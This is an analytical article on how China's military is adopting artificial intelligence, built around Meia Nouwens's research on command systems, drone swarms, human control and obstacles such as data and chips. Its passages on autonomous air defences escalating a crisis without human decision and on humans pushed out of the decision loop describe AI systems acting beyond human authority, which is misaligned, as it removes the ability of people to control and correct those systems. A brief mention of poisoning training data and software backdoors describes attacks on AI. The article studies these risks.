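# Meia Nouwens on how China's military is adopting artificial intelligence

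## What intelligentization means and how Nouwens studies it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Xi Jinping, who leads the party and chairs the commission that commands the PLA, has told it to build artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies into its equipment and its way of fighting. The PLA calls this intelligentization, and it calls the kind of war it expects to follow intelligentized warfare. China publishes little about how far the work has gone. Meia Nouwens is one of the researchers abroad who piece together its progress from military newspapers, academic journals, purchasing notices and speeches.

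Nouwens is a senior fellow specializing in China's security and defence policy at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. She also leads its China Programme, according to APLN's *Meia Nouwens*, a profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. She held both roles by January 2023, as USCC's *Meia Nouwens* (2023) records, and before joining the IISS she worked for the European Union's diplomatic service in Taipei and New Zealand. Her fullest treatment of the PLA and AI is *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), a chapter in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*, which Benjamin Frohman and Jeremy Rausch edited for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute. It followed two IISS reports that she co-authored, published in 2018 and 2023. She also gave evidence to British members of parliament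 for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *China's Military Ambitions* (2021). An older profile, the Lowy Institute's *Meia Nouwens*, adds that she contributes to the China assessments in *The Military Balance*, the IISS's yearly survey of armed forces, whose unsigned entries represent the institute's views rather than her own.

### The three stages and their deadlines

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages, which Nouwens defines briefly. Mechanization means modern platforms and equipment, standardized across the force. Informatization means a networked force whose units can access and share data. Intelligentization means integrating emerging technologies across the PLA.

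*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates the push for mechanization to the 1980s, when the PLA wanted armoured carriers and fighting vehicles, mostly for troops along China's land borders. Informatization became the main effort in the 1990s, and intelligentization first appeared in China's defence white paper of 2015. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) explains that PLA theorists also link each stage to a different arena. They see mechanized war as centred on physical space and informatized war as centred on information. They expect intelligentized war to centre on a "cognitive space" in which the side that thinks and decides better has the edge.

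Xi set most of the timetable in a speech to the party congress of October 2017 and added the 2027 goal three years later.

| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Basic mechanization, and progress on informatization |
| 2027 | Progress on all three stages together; a fully mechanized and informatized force |
| 2035 | Completed military modernization |
| Mid-century | A "world-class" military |

The 2020 guidance changed both the timetable and the order of the stages. Xi had earlier described a progression that ended in intelligentization, but under the guidance all three stages were to advance at once. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reads the official wording the same way.

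In practice, the stages had never followed one another neatly. The PLA announced in 2020 that it had "basically achieved" mechanization, but Fedasiuk and colleagues cite the analyst Dean Cheng, who described an uneven force in which some units had drones and data links while others were still exchanging towed guns for self-propelled ones. Working on every stage at once lets the advanced units move ahead without waiting for the rest. It is also risky, because military AI depends on data and the PLA is adding it to a network that it has not finished building.

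Frohman and Rausch write that Xi has instructed the PLA to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027, its centenary. Neither that instruction nor the PLA's modernization goal for 2027 is a deadline for completing intelligentization. Yuan (2026) ties intelligentization to the 2035 milestone, as one of the pillars of a world-class military. Nouwens also finds that the PLA plans to integrate AI across the force by its 2035 and 2049 milestones, but calls the specific goals for those dates vague, which leaves outsiders very little to measure progress against.

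### Why the PLA wants AI

The PLA is changing its theory of how to win wars along with its equipment. In the view Nouwens sets out, past wars were fought between conventionally armed forces, and superior numbers of people and weapons were key. The PLA now expects "systems confrontation", a contest between networks of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons. A military wins through "systems destruction warfare", attacking the network that lets the enemy's forces fight together. A missile battery with every launcher intact may still be useless if it has lost the radar that finds its targets or the link that carries its orders.

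Speed matters here because of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making developed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A commander observes what is happening, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, then begins again with the changed situation. The side that completes the loop sooner acts on current information, while its opponent responds to a situation that has already changed.

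The argument for AI starts from two pressures on that loop. War is getting faster, which leaves less time for each turn, and armed forces are collecting far more data from a larger battlefield, which makes each turn harder. In a 2021 PLA Daily article that Nouwens quotes, three authors argued that a late decision at one level of command lengthens the combat cycle of the level below, and that the effect grows step by step. Eventually, the argument goes, commanders need to work faster than a human can, and computers have to make up the difference. This is why Nouwens concentrates on command and control (C2), the work of understanding a situation, deciding and directing forces, and on the "command brain" that some PLA authors want to build for it.

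The last step is the weakest. Many militaries recognize the problem of having too much data and too little time, but the claim that a machine's quicker decision will also be a good one is a prediction, and the PLA has no recent combat experience to test it against. Not all Chinese authors are convinced either. Nouwens, drawing on the American study *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (CNA, 2021), reports that most Chinese scholarly writing still treats people as the decisive factor in war.

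Rivalry is another motive, and earlier PLA writings present intelligentization as an answer to American and Russian investment. In 2017 Shi Haiming of China's National University of Defense Technology described the United States as running AI projects in every military field, with Russia speeding up behind it. Others see an opportunity, hoping that a new technology will let an army that is behind in the old one come out ahead. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), another CSET study, cites Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentization a rare chance to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver does on a bend.

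Much of the technology would come from outside the armed forces, through military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian industry and research for military development. In another chapter of Frohman and Rausch's volume, Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata trace the term to Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, who first used it in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. It aims to remove barriers between the civilian and military sectors so that work in universities, private companies and state enterprises serves both the economy and the PLA. The phrase now appears less often in official documents, and the five-year plan for 2021–25 omits it. Tobin and her co-authors argue that the policy continues under a broader slogan about an integrated "national strategic system and capabilities". For Nouwens, military-civil fusion means the PLA can work with a growing civilian AI industry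 or buy its products off the shelf. One of her examples is China's video-game companies, whose AI could help the PLA build better wargames.

### A loose term

Nouwens's definition of intelligentization is broad enough to cover almost any new technology. Stokes is a little more specific, listing AI, quantum computing and big data, but also includes "other emerging technologies". CSET's researchers put AI at the centre. Bresnick defines the term as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence, while Fedasiuk and colleagues describe a force of networked, intelligent and autonomous systems with AI as its basis. Takagi (2025), a Japanese army officer, defines it most narrowly in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, as the concept of using AI-based weapons systems.

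Because of these differences, two careful researchers could disagree about how intelligentized the same army is. An AI program that schedules truck repairs counts as intelligentization for Nouwens and Bresnick, but not under Takagi's wording. Quantum sensors that contain no AI would fit Nouwens's definition but fit the CSET ones poorly.

In 2021 Bassler and Noon found that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it. Three years later Bresnick reported that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and called the definitions in circulation "purposefully vague". The Hudson Institute also finds no official definition, though it quotes one that several Chinese researchers use. That definition describes a kind of war rather than a programme of modernization. In such a war, forces carry out combined operations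 in every domain, from land to cyberspace and the human mind, using intelligent weapons and matching methods, supported by a network of connected devices.

Mayer (2025) takes a different view in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, arguing that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text published by China's National Defense University, turned intelligentized warfare into doctrine by making it the dominant model of future conflict. This is evidence that the idea is important to the PLA, but weaker evidence that its meaning is settled. Mayer quotes no definition from the book, which came out before Bassler and Noon wrote. The PLA still seems to be developing the theory, since new regulations described in the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* direct military theorists to work out how a force wins informatized and intelligentized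 wars. The 2021 finding therefore probably still holds in its strict sense, that the PLA treats the concept as important but has not published an agreed meaning for it.

### The 2025 chapter and its sources

Nouwens set out to review research on the PLA's integration of AI up to 2024 and to update it from Chinese sources where possible. The chapter addresses three questions. What do the PLA's own assessments show about present and future uses of AI, especially in command and control? Do PLA debates match what Western analysts believe China is aiming for, or is the PLA trying things those analysts have missed? And what does the PLA literature show about the risks and weaknesses China faces in reaching its goals?

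The second question is unusual because it makes the Western literature part of what Nouwens is testing. That literature includes the CNA and CSET studies and Elsa Kania's work on wargaming and on the command of nuclear forces. The Chinese material consists mainly of articles in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, and papers from Chinese academic journals. Many of the authors teach or do research at military institutions such as the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Science. Others come from civilian universities or the defence industry.

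Nouwens admits two limits to this method. PLA Daily authors who work at PLA institutions may be giving personal views that don't reflect any research under way in the force. The academic papers introduce selection bias, because China has steadily restricted foreign access to its journal databases and a significant body of research is probably unavailable abroad. Censors may well withhold the most sensitive work first, in which case the remaining papers would lean towards general and speculative writing and make the PLA's research look more speculative than it is.

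The weight a PLA Daily article deserves is debatable. The Strategist's *China military watch* ranks the party's military theory first, followed by the strategic principles of the Central Military Commission and then by operational concepts and doctrine. Official military media feed into those concepts from a lower level. Some articles may still carry authority. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a US Air Force research institute translated a PLA Daily article on the future of air war and judged it to have "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". Nouwens's caution is the safer general rule, because an article can be orthodox without describing anything the PLA has built.

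Bresnick used similar material and explained more explicitly how he interpreted it. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of those 59. He warns that even they may not know about the latest systems or be allowed to discuss them, and that they may censor themselves. But he takes the articles seriously because the writers are addressing other Chinese specialists, whom they have little reason to mislead. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treats a recommendation to develop a capability as a sign that the PLA lacks it.

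Nouwens gives no comparable count of articles and no search terms, so readers cannot repeat her search or tell how many authors she means when she writes that almost all of them mention a problem. A newer study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. It also found authors who want AI to link the force together and who are starting to recognize major obstacles. This agreement gives her findings some support, but less than if the two studies had used different kinds of sources.

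Such writing is good evidence of which ideas are circulating, which foreign wars Chinese officers are studying and which shortcomings they will admit in print, but poor evidence of what the PLA owns or can do. For instance, Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary urged the force to integrate AI faster and described AI-driven warfare as at a "turning point". The commentary shows what lesson the newspaper wants officers to draw, but not whether any unit has received a new system.

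## From AI in weapons to AI in command

According to Nouwens, up to 2024 the PLA had mostly put AI into weapons and supporting work. The research she reviews sorts military uses of AI into seven groups: autonomous vehicles; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; maintenance and logistics; information and electronic warfare; simulation and training; command and control; and automatic target recognition. Earlier studies had found few AI purchases for command and control, but PLA authors were writing about this use in growing detail.

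### Drones, surveillance data and spare parts

Drones are the most visible of these uses. China has a large civilian drone industry, and its companies can fly drones in swarms, groups whose members coordinate with one another. Nouwens, following Jacob Stokes, expects the military to benefit from that skill fairly quickly. Stokes's February 2024 testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, describes a range of autonomy from fully remote-controlled aircraft to machines that navigate, choose targets and fire by themselves. He judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". Nouwens reports him as judging that China had not yet developed fully autonomous lethal systems, which is a weaker claim, since a weapon can have a good deal of autonomy and still need a person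 to fire it.

PLA writing from the same period supports him. An April article in PLA Daily (2023) conceded that uncrewed combat platforms had little intelligence or autonomy. It called for machines that could hold formation, avoid threats and carry out a crewed vehicle's orders with relative independence.

In January 2026 state television reported a test at the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) write in *PLA Watch* that the software assigns the tasks and the drones switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. The soldier sets objectives and monitors the swarm's status while algorithms fly the drones and prevent collisions, according to DroneXL (2026). By March the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) had unveiled Atlas, which lets one operator control up to 96 drones,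 according to the OECD's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that CETC's engineers claim the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal" and without human control. Wang and colleagues also point to footage of an uncrewed GJ-11 flying in a team with a crewed J-20 fighter.

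Stokes's judgement therefore looks dated as a description of how Chinese drones fly and divide up tasks. But none of these demonstrations shows whether the PLA has a weapon that selects and attacks a target without a human decision. The original sources for both swarms are state television and a company with a commercial interest. DroneXL adds that the 200-drone test almost certainly took place in controlled conditions, and that one soldier could not take over 200 flight paths if the automation failed. Wang and colleagues still class swarming as a capability under development. Training has moved further. Morris and colleagues find that drone warfare, which used to appear in one-off exercises, is now a regular part of the PLA's annual training requirements.

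Software for sorting surveillance data is harder to track, since it doesn't show up in satellite images. In 2024, Stokes thought the PLA probably already used basic AI for some surveillance tasks. He expected it to draw on the image recognition and huge stores of data that the Chinese state has built up by watching its own population.

He also expected the military to use AI early for predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that a crew can replace it first. Businesses already do this in much the same way. Evidence of AI use in logistics more broadly has since improved. Wang and colleagues found that army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage warehouses, and Chinese media describe such projects in detail, which they rarely do for weapons. On maintenance, Wang and colleagues mainly describe research, including proposals for humanoid robots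 that would repair equipment in the field.

### From sensor data to orders

Some of this software already comes close to command. Stokes cites an April 2023 news report that the PLA had tested an AI system to help aim artillery. An intelligent battlefield command system would go much further, linking every step from the first sensor reading to the order to fire.

The sequence starts with data from sources including satellite images, reconnaissance drones, underwater detection and electronic monitoring, according to a February article in PLA Daily (2020). The data arrive in different formats and may conflict, so the system would first have to combine them and pick out what matters. It would then assess the situation by identifying targets, judging which are dangerous and tracking changes as they happen.

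In *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入*, a PLA Daily article on bringing AI into command decisions, Zhou, Liu and Zhang (2022) want planning software that tests a plan in simulation before anyone carries it out. They say commanders have tended to wait for the result of one action before deciding on the next. With good enough forecasts, a commander could adjust the next move in advance.

In the last step, the system would assign forces and weapons. Two writers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, quoted by Wang and colleagues, compare this to dispatching orders. Planners would issue a live list of targets instead of deciding beforehand which unit strikes which target. The software would then compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the tasks, whereas a decision-support system would only make a proposal and wait for an officer to decide. In the PLA Daily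 articles that Nouwens reviews, people remain involved at first, but the articles suggest that later systems could act independently.

The argument from speed rests partly on figures for the length of the OODA loop. According to an article in PLA Daily (2021), the loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020, the article says, armed drones could find and strike targets almost at once. This last example describes a drone attacking something it has just seen. Faster drones do little to speed up the planning of a campaign, which takes many such decisions as well as choices about supply, timing and acceptable losses.

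Wang and colleagues consider existing AI well suited to finding and classifying targets. But they doubt that the AI of late 2025 could handle tactical decisions in ambiguous conditions, because it lacked a robust model of how the world works, including the causes of events and the risks of a mission.

Parts of such a system exist, but they do not amount to the complete command brain. According to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), CETC displayed a command system for joint operations at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow and advertised it as able to process surveillance data and assist commanders. The PLA has also tested AI decision-support systems in wargames and has been moving them towards operational use, reportedly including a series called War Skull from the National University of Defense Technology. More recent research explores using large language models, the technology behind chatbots,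 to process information and draft courses of action. The PLA has also issued tenders for decision-support systems.

### Command at the edge

Several authors Nouwens reads want to move decisions outwards, although the phrase "command brain" suggests one powerful computer at headquarters. They want decisions made at what they call the edge, meaning the nodes nearest the fighting that collect intelligence, pass it on or act on it, as an attack drone does. These nodes would carry enough computing power to process data themselves.

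Normally, a sensor sends data up to a headquarters, which decides and sends an order back down. That takes time, and it fails if the enemy cuts the link. In edge command, a node with the authority to decide responds as soon as its own data change. The command structure becomes flatter, and command brains in the cloud connect the scattered nodes. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology are studying what information the nodes need, both when the central cloud can do the computing and when they have to work without it.

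Edge command fits awkwardly with an army that the party insists on controlling closely. Kania describes an existing compromise in which the PLA centralizes command at the strategic level but expects battlefield commanders to use their initiative. Edge command would extend some of that initiative to machines. It would also depend on good communications, at least between engagements, because nodes with different information about the battle may work against each other.

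### What the machine may decide

Nouwens describes a three-level scheme for dividing authority between people and AI. Yuan Yi, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun, of the Academy of Military Science's Institute of War Studies, proposed it in April 2019.

| Level | Decisions | Who would make them |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Tasks such as air defence, where human reactions are too slow | AI, except in politically sensitive or special-purpose tasks and complex combat environments, such as special operations, which humans would command directly |
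| Campaign | When to start and end a campaign; its direction; who commands it; how to group forces and assign tasks; use of important technical weapons; choice of targets; allocation of combat resources | AI would take over part of campaign command, with these decisions given as examples |
| Strategic | When to start and end a war; who holds strategic command; allocation of strategic resources; control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Humans, with AI in a supporting role |

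The authors would transfer some campaign decisions to AI because they expect campaigns to become shorter. They keep strategic command in human hands because it carries high risks and involves politics, economics and diplomacy. Stokes similarly expected AI to be used first for tactical and operational command, with Chinese leaders hesitating to use it for strategic decisions.

The campaign row is surprising because it includes appointing and dismissing commanders, which, unlike choosing targets, is not a familiar job for military software. Other PLA writing seems more cautious. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) surveys literature in which officers and AI complement each other in making decisions. The Japanese original (2020) describes humans leaving the front line to decide strategy and command campaigns. The 2019 scheme comes from a newspaper article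 by three researchers and does not bind the PLA.

Nouwens finds that the scheme does not seem to allow for tactical or campaign-level decisions that might have strategic effects, or to specify how automation should change when they do. In an invented example, during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which no one has yet fired a shot, the automated air defences of a Chinese destroyer classify an approaching patrol aircraft as an attacker and shoot it down within seconds. Air defence is a tactical task, so the scheme leaves the decision to the machine. But shooting down the aircraft could start a war, a decision the scheme reserves for human leaders. The exception for politically sensitive tasks might cover the case, but only if someone had recognized the danger and restricted the system before the aircraft appeared.

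A similar problem arises one level up. If a war consisted of a single campaign, an AI that decided when to start the campaign would also be deciding when to start the war.

At least one PLA author has recognized this kind of danger, warning in a May 2020 PLA Daily article that human supervision could weaken or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. The author argued that with less time to react, each side would be more tempted to strike first. The warning is about escalation in general, however, and includes no rule for recognizing which tactical decisions need a human.

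### The argument over the loop

Military writers usually describe human control by a person's position relative to the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither.

PLA authors disagree about what role people should have. Most of the Chinese researchers in the studies Nouwens draws on accept that the speed of decision-making will eventually push humans out of the loop, but Nouwens thinks this unlikely for now. The PLA Daily article of February 2020 calls informatized war a contest with the "human in the loop" and intelligentized war one with "data in the loop". Its author wants people to assist the machines that process reconnaissance data, whereas today the machines assist people. Zhou and colleagues instead start from the principle that humans lead and machines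 help. They want human judgement brought in at critical moments, and clear limits on the level and scope of AI's role. But they conclude by calling for a move from assisted decisions to intelligent ones.

Other authors argue that too much human participation will lose a fast intelligentized war, and that too little will produce outcomes nobody can predict. They would keep people in the loop so that someone can press "the pause key" in an emergency. But a pause key puts that person on the loop rather than in it, because the system keeps acting until someone stops it. It works only if the person notices the error in time, but the argument for automated air defence is that people react too slowly.

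Kania finds the PLA's approach "relatively pragmatic" compared with debates in NATO forces. Chinese writers ask which arrangement gives an operational advantage, and they are less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. The arrangement they prefer could therefore change as the machines improve.

How far the PLA should trust a command system also depends on how well it can test the system. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the PLA's National Defense University argue that evaluation has to develop ahead of the system. They propose three teams. One, made up of expert evaluators, would choose the measures, plan the tests and draw the conclusions. A second would run the system against an opponent, and a third, technical team would maintain the platform and collect and analyse the data. As Nouwens reports it, the proposal leaves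 open who would have final responsibility for the evaluation.

### Attacking the enemy's decisions

A force that relies on AI to decide gives its enemy something new to attack. Nouwens describes four forms of attack in PLA writing:

- Data warfare cuts off or disrupts the enemy's sources of data, so that its systems respond wrongly.
- Computing-power warfare destroys or paralyses the cloud-computing nodes and networks that process the data.
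- Algorithm warfare exploits flaws in the enemy's programs and in the strategies they follow.
- Brain-control warfare uses cyber, electromagnetic and biological technologies to influence commanders' judgement and weaken their will to resist.

She cites the PLA Daily article by Zhou and colleagues for this list, but the version that a Chinese news site republished does not contain it. That version does include the related idea of using AI to search data about the enemy for signs of confusion, error or weakness.

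The four differ greatly in credibility. Attacks on data and computing extend what the PLA already prepares to do. Kania shows that it has spent decades building cyber and electronic warfare forces to disable enemy command networks. Deception also extends existing preparations. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) opens with an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side seemed to have destroyed the other's artillery but had walked into a trap. Nouwens found little detail on algorithm warfare, and brain-control warfare, at least in its biological form, seems speculative.

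Stokes expected the PLA's first command-related use of AI to be attacking enemy command, because AI for cyber operations was already relatively mature. The PLA could therefore try to disable an American command system long before it had a comparable one of its own.

### Simulation, the part already in use

The PLA already uses AI-enabled simulation for command training and wargaming. Nouwens considers the simulation technology more mature than the command system.

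The first is practice for officers who have not fought a war. Software can recreate a historical battle so that commanders can review its key decisions, or simulate an opponent for them to fight before a major exercise. Commanders can test a concept, rehearse a procedure and look for weak points. Some PLA articles also describe using simulations during operations and combining the virtual battle with the real one. Nouwens takes this to suggest digital twins, which are computer models that follow a real force as it changes. An author at the National University of Defense Technology expects repeated simulations to improve coordination within and between the PLA's theatre commands. Nouwens infers that the PLA was still working out its command procedures after its reorganization.

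The second purpose is to train the command system itself. The PLA is short of military data, and simulated battles can produce more. A PLA Daily article from December 2023 describes an AI that competes against humans on a virtual battlefield and improves its algorithm as it goes, with generative AI playing an important part. The article adds that commanders would come to understand the system through the same training.

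In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Kania writes that the match set off a debate in the PLA about the future of command. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but the designers of a wargame have to supply the rules, including how an enemy thinks and how well its weapons work. An AI can become very good at winning under those assumptions. PLA wargaming experts recognize that real battlefields are far more complex and uncertain.

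Chang's article in a Taiwanese navy journal, *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, warns that War Skull and another system, Prophet, can infer the position of forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. Success in a wargame would not show that the systems could do this against real camouflage and decoys.

Nouwens found no timetable for the command brain and concludes that the PLA will not be able to operate it in the near term. Brain-computer interfaces, which some PLA authors say the command brain will need, are even further off. These would read a commander's brain activity through neural probes and turn thoughts into words or actions on the battlefield. One proposal would keep the commander connected to the system during sleep, so that command could continue through the night.

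## Obstacles and risks

Almost all the authors Nouwens consulted say that the PLA lacks accurate military data to train an AI command system. China's last war was more than four decades ago. Exercises produce some data, but the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study warn that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. A system that performs well in exercises could therefore still fail in combat.

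Some of the data the PLA does have is hard to use. Bresnick cites experts from the Dalian Naval Academy who say personnel write some military data on paper and seldom digitize it, which introduces errors and prevents other units from getting it. Even a war would not solve the problem completely, because someone has to label each example before most systems can learn from it, and in battle nobody may know whether a radar contact was a missile launcher or a decoy.

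Wang and colleagues find the data shortage especially clear underwater, where sensors detect little and few data sets exist, and in complex air combat. PLA researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements and adding simulated examples. They also want algorithms that need fewer examples, including ones that apply what they learned from a similar problem. These methods make better use of limited data, but people must still judge correctly which problems are similar to a future war.

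### The complaint about language

Some Chinese researchers also see the shortage of Chinese-language data as an obstacle. English accounts for 57% of open-access AI data sets and Chinese for 6%, according to OECD figures that Nouwens cites. The researchers say Chinese makes up only 0.1% of ChatGPT's training data. They conclude that ChatGPT is less logical and accurate in Chinese, and that using it in Mandarin to make decisions raises the risk of failure or loss of control. Nouwens doesn't see why this should worry the PLA, since Beijing has reportedly restricted access to ChatGPT.

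The percentages are a poor guide to what a Chinese developer can do, because a small share of an enormous collection can still be a lot of text. Chinese companies can also gather their own text. In 2023 Chinese researchers judged that the programs of Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba were far behind ChatGPT. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that appeared to outperform leading American ones on a range of tasks, according to *Hawkish AI?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are now also among the leading Chinese models.

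Their progress answers most of the complaint, because a Chinese officer no longer needs an American product to get capable AI. But that progress does not supply combat data. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET explain that military AI needs material that isn't readily available on the internet, such as classified images of equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. A chatbot that can summarize a destroyer's manual may still be unable to recognize the ship's radar from its signal.

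### Advice that is hard to check

A neural network's output depends on numerical settings adjusted during training, so even its builders often cannot trace why it recommended one plan over another. A commander who receives a plan without reasons can accept it on trust or spend time checking it, losing the speed that made AI attractive. The writers Bresnick read worry about officers who distrust the machine and about officers who trust it too much. They also doubt that testing can settle how far to trust a system, because no tests can cover every situation a war might produce.

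PLA researchers worry about a system's mistakes as well as its reasoning. Wang and colleagues report fears that AI will make errors no human would, and that officers may miss them because they are so hard to imagine. AI may also create "information cocoons", in which users overlook whatever the system hasn't selected for them. Biased data make this worse. For example, a model trained mostly on pictures of warships in open water might misidentify them in a crowded strait.

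Nouwens thought DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was too recent to judge reliably how useful it would be to the PLA. She mentions reports that DeepSeek built R1 by distilling ChatGPT, which means training the new model on ChatGPT's answers. She also cites Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, which competes with DeepSeek. Li said that DeepSeek's model invents more false information than domestic alternatives and is slower and more expensive. Nouwens points to the CSIS study as evidence of political bias, and asks what would happen if the PLA used DeepSeek for decision support and its recommendations did not match the Party's aims.

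The study used a benchmark described in detail by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Experts wrote 400 scenarios about international relations, and each model had to choose between two or three responses. The researchers swapped the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. CSIS found DeepSeek significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on questions about escalation.

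This is weaker evidence about the PLA than it first appears. CSIS tested DeepSeek-V3 rather than R1, and Google's Gemini and a small model from Meta gave similarly hawkish advice, so the tendency is not unique to Chinese AI. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A PLA planner asking on China's behalf might therefore get milder advice than an American planner would. The benchmark also has no correct answers, as Jensen and colleagues stress, so it measures a model's preferences rather than its mistakes. Nouwens's question still applies, because advice too mild for the Party's purposes would also be a mismatch.

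### Networks, money and people

The PLA's command system would be vulnerable to the kinds of attack that PLA writers propose against an enemy's. Nouwens quotes a PLA Daily article that calls a command system dependent on data security "the Achilles heel of the entire combat system". An enemy might do the most harm by altering the training data, so that the system kept running but gave wrong answers. PLA researchers also worry about backdoors in the software and attacks on the power plants that supply the system. In 2021 the IISS placed China in the second tier of cyber powers, partly because its core defences were weak compared with those of the United States.

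The network is uneven. Some of the authors Bresnick read say it is often impossible to send information from a ship, aircraft or vehicle to a processing centre in real time. A command brain would then be planning with outdated information about the battle. Different standards also cause delays, because if two services record the same target in different formats, someone has to reconcile the records before the software can combine them. Authors cited by Nouwens add that privacy rules hinder data sharing.

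Data ownership is also unsettled. The PLA expects to work with private data contractors under military-civil fusion, and Yang Xiaodan of the National Defense University argued in 2019 that data from military projects should belong to the military. Without clear rules, a contractor could keep data that the PLA later needs to retrain a system. Yang also warned that collecting data at sea is expensive and that the PLA's funds were "still extremely limited". He proposed that the navy decide which data it needs, and what they cost, before gathering them. Nouwens presents the shortage of funds as an effect of a longer economic slowdown, but a 2019 article about the price of equipment and communications is weak evidence for that.

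Officers would have to understand an AI system well enough to question it. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, cited by Wang and colleagues, argues that AI cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must ask suitable questions and know its limits. The PLA already complains of "five incapables", its term for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. Officers who misjudge situations are unlikely to notice errors in the software's assessments.

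A 2022 PLA Daily article that Nouwens reviews recommends pairing commanders with scientists and testing commanders' scientific knowledge when selecting them. The PLA has begun to train more specialists. In June 2025 it announced a new university for its Information Support Force, the branch that runs its networks. The university's majors include big data. Its graduates will be technical officers, however, and changing the commanders they advise will take longer.

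### The missing chips

Foreign analysts expect American export controls on advanced chips to slow the PLA's work on AI command. Nouwens did not find this view in the PLA-linked or Chinese research she collected, and she suggests that the subject may be too politically sensitive to discuss.

Timing may partly explain the silence. Most of the PLA-linked articles Nouwens cites on risks and weaknesses predate the sweeping controls the United States announced in October 2022, as do the vast majority of the articles in Bresnick's study, although a few of those already called for China to develop its own semiconductors. One industry leader in that study also wrote about foreign restrictions, warning that Chinese sensor companies might find it "impossible" to obtain the best technology from developed countries.

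China's computing power is limited, whether or not PLA authors discuss it. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to a separate article in Foreign Affairs. War on the Rocks reports that DeepSeek has optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips and, because computing power is scarce, prefers state-backed investors who can provide it. Some restricted chips still get past export controls. A Hoover Institution reading list includes a Reuters report from March 2026 that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing such chips.

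### Where three reviews agree

Readers can check Nouwens's list against the studies by Bresnick and by Wang and colleagues. Bresnick reviewed articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang and colleagues reviewed articles from January 2024 to July 2025, sometimes reading only an abstract because the full article was not online.

| Problem | Nouwens | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military data | Almost all authors mention it | Scarce, disorganized and hard to share | Scarce and poorly integrated |
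| Unreliable or opaque AI | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | Yes, including false outputs |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks and standards | Yes | Yes, along with sensors and testing | Mainly standards for measurement |
| Officers' skills | Yes | Outside the study's scope | Yes |
| Political control of AI | Yes | Outside the study's scope | No articles specifically about it |
| Escalation | Nouwens's own warning | A worry for most authors | Little attention |

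The agreement on data is the most useful result because it spans several years in which AI improved greatly, and better algorithms have evidently not ended the complaint.

### Can the Party trust the machine?

Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the PLA's leaders might turn to AI command to bypass disloyal people, since software cannot be bribed and has no career interests. She cites no PLA author who proposes this.

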